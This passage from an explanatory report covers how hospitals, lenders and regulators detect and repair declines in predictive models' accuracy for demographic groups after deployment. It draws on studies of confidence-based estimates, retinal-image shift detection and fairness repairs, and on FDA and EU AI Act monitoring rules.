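Calculating error rates also requires knowing the outcomes, which may take years. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, use a method that estimates performance from the model's confidence. If a calibrated model flags 100 people with an average risk of 60%, about 60 of the flags should be correct. A hospital can make this estimate separately for each group on the day of the predictions.

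The accuracy of the estimate depends on the calibration. An estimate based on the outdated arrest scores in Chicago, for example, would have shown no problem. The method can reveal the effect of a covariate shift when a model receives more cases that it scores with low confidence, but it can completely miss an outcome shift.

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether explanations of individual predictions could warn of a decline. They added random noise to the inputs of models trained on several datasets, including COMPAS. False positive rates rose for protected groups, while a widely used measure of each input's importance stayed much the same. A model can rely on the same inputs as before and still be wrong more often about one group. Random noise only crudely imitates real change, so the experiment shows that explanations can miss a decline, but not how often they do.

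A hospital can use estimates and input checks to decide where to look first, then collect outcomes for a random sample from each group. The sample should include people the model did not flag, since any missed cases will be among them.

### Changes that only the images show

A hospital's records may contain no sign of a shift that affects its images. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied such shifts using 130,486 photographs of the retina. Their model's true positive rate for diabetic eye disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients. If the model served more patients from a group with a low rate, it would miss a larger share of cases. The 50% is very uncertain because only 261 test images came from Native American patients, and the published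 rates imply that about 45 of them showed such disease.

To detect this shift, Koch and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish old photographs from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two sets differ. The test does not require knowing the patients' ethnicity or sex. Checking for strange images would miss the shift, because each new photograph resembles some of the old ones and only the mix has changed.

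With about 1,000 images, this test always detected a shift to poorer image quality or to patients with other illnesses. A shift in patients' sex was much harder to detect, because people cannot see a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. The test needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time. Missing this shift would have done little harm, since the model caught 66% of referable cases in both women and men.

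Shifts toward ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a shift toward Latin American patients, who made up most of it. This helps safety if models tend to do worst on groups that were rare in their training data. The test only shows that two sets of images differ, so someone still has to obtain diagnoses for some of the new images to learn whether the model has become less accurate, and for which patients.

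### When the model is not at fault

A better model would not always close a confirmed gap. Suppose a model estimates everyone's risk perfectly and predicts disease only when the risk is above 50%. It will be wrong for 10% of people with a 10% risk and 40% of people with a 40% risk. If everyone in one group has a 10% risk, while half of another group has a 10% risk and half has a 40% risk, the error rates are 10% and 25%, and no model could lower them with the same inputs.

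Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that such differences are normal when groups differ in health or living conditions. They recommend also comparing people with similar inputs or scores, or weighting the groups to make them comparable. In the example, people with the same risk have the same error rate whatever their group, so the gap comes from the groups' different mixes of risk levels. Retraining would not close the gap, but a new blood test might, if it identified which of the 40%-risk patients were sick.

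The gap may still matter morally. If poverty makes a group's illness harder to predict, its members face more errors even though the model is as good as it can be. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that equal results can hide a problem. When people's inclusion in the data depends on both their outcome and another trait, such as their group, neither a simple comparison nor a weighted one is reliable without further assumptions about how people were selected.

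### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on what caused the decline. Checking the data should come first, as the readmission case shows, because any other repair can hide a faulty variable.

Recalibrating a group's scores suits models whose risk estimates doctors read directly, such as the risk of death in intensive care. It is not a dependable way to equalize errors. In KAISEN, Roy and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for each insurance group, and then also gave each group its own threshold. The averages over 48 runs were:

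| | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration error | Runs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.9 points | 6.4 points | |
| Group recalibration | 51.8 points | 5.8 points | 19 of 48 |
| Group recalibration and thresholds | 22.4 points | 5.8 points | 48 of 48 |

Recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate on average but widened the gap between groups in 28 runs. If the model had underestimated risk for a sicker group, correcting the predictions moves more of that group's sick and healthy members above a common threshold. This may bring the group's true positive rate closer to the other group's while moving its false positive rate further away.

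Group thresholds change error rates directly, which explains their better record. They cannot improve how well the model ranks patients, so reducing missed cases still means more false alarms, and vice versa. They also require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and some laws restrict treating people differently on that basis. KAISEN's patients were all artificial and came from a single simulation, so the 48 successes there do not guarantee success in a hospital.

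Thresholds can also widen a gap that was small to begin with. In Narla's evaluation, they reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that began with a gap above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that began below 5 points. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared after Narla either excluded tiny groups or chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on.

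A threshold repair can make prediction rates almost equal across groups and still have a bad result, which a lender that looks only at the ratio between those rates would miss. One lending model in the evaluation predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Separate thresholds made the rates almost equal, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, when only 20% of all borrowers actually defaulted. Before the repair, it had predicted default for less than 4%. Part of the increase came from a change in how the procedure balanced the two kinds of error, not from the fairness rule.

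Retraining is the main option when an outcome shift has changed which members of a group are at risk. Updating a model on the whole population tends to fit it to the largest group, as happened in the veterans' hospitals. An update targeted at the affected group is therefore attractive in principle, but it needs enough recent outcomes from that group. The minority group with 50 sick patients a year could provide enough data to set a new threshold, but hardly enough to train a new model with dozens of inputs. If the new model will be moved between hospitals, retraining can also include removing demographic shortcuts.

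If the group is too small for any of these repairs, the hospital can stop using the model for that group and have doctors assess those patients instead. The eye-screening program in Tamil Nadu did something similar when it referred patients whose photographs the model could not read. This is safer only if the people who take over make better decisions than the model. When Amsterdam returned every welfare application to its caseworkers, it avoided the model's errors, but applicants were again subject to the caseworkers' errors.

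### What regulators require after deployment

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, so its rules do not cover welfare models or risk scores in court. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. They also pointed to two newer FDA initiatives: a set of guiding principles for machine learning and the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes updates in advance. Neither creates a general duty to compare error rates between demographic groups. The FDA may have changed its requirements between then and late 2026.

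The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and safety components for robot-assisted surgery among the "high-risk" uses covered by the European Union's AI Act. The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime and to check that the system still complies with the Act.

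Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for suppliers, by September 2, 2027.

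It is unclear whether the monitoring duty has begun for regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology law, lists the duty as applying since August 2, 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to say which systems the duty would cover before 2028.

Article 72 does not explicitly require checks by demographic group. But the Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to detect and correct biases that could lead to discrimination, so they may need results by group to show that their systems still comply. Hospitals, banks and cities that only use such a system have no equivalent duty under the new Article 4a. This article allows but explicitly does not require them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

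Article 4a removes one obstacle to finding a decline in a group whose membership isn't recorded, but its conditions fit a single audit better than continuous monitoring. It allows the use of sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Whoever uses the sensitive data must also delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A cumulative-sum alarm, for example, would need new data on group membership for as long as the model was in use.

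The high-risk rules exempt systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A shift in the population doesn't change a system's design, so a bank could keep using an old credit model that had become unfair to one group without coming under these rules, but a major redesign to repair the model could bring it under them.
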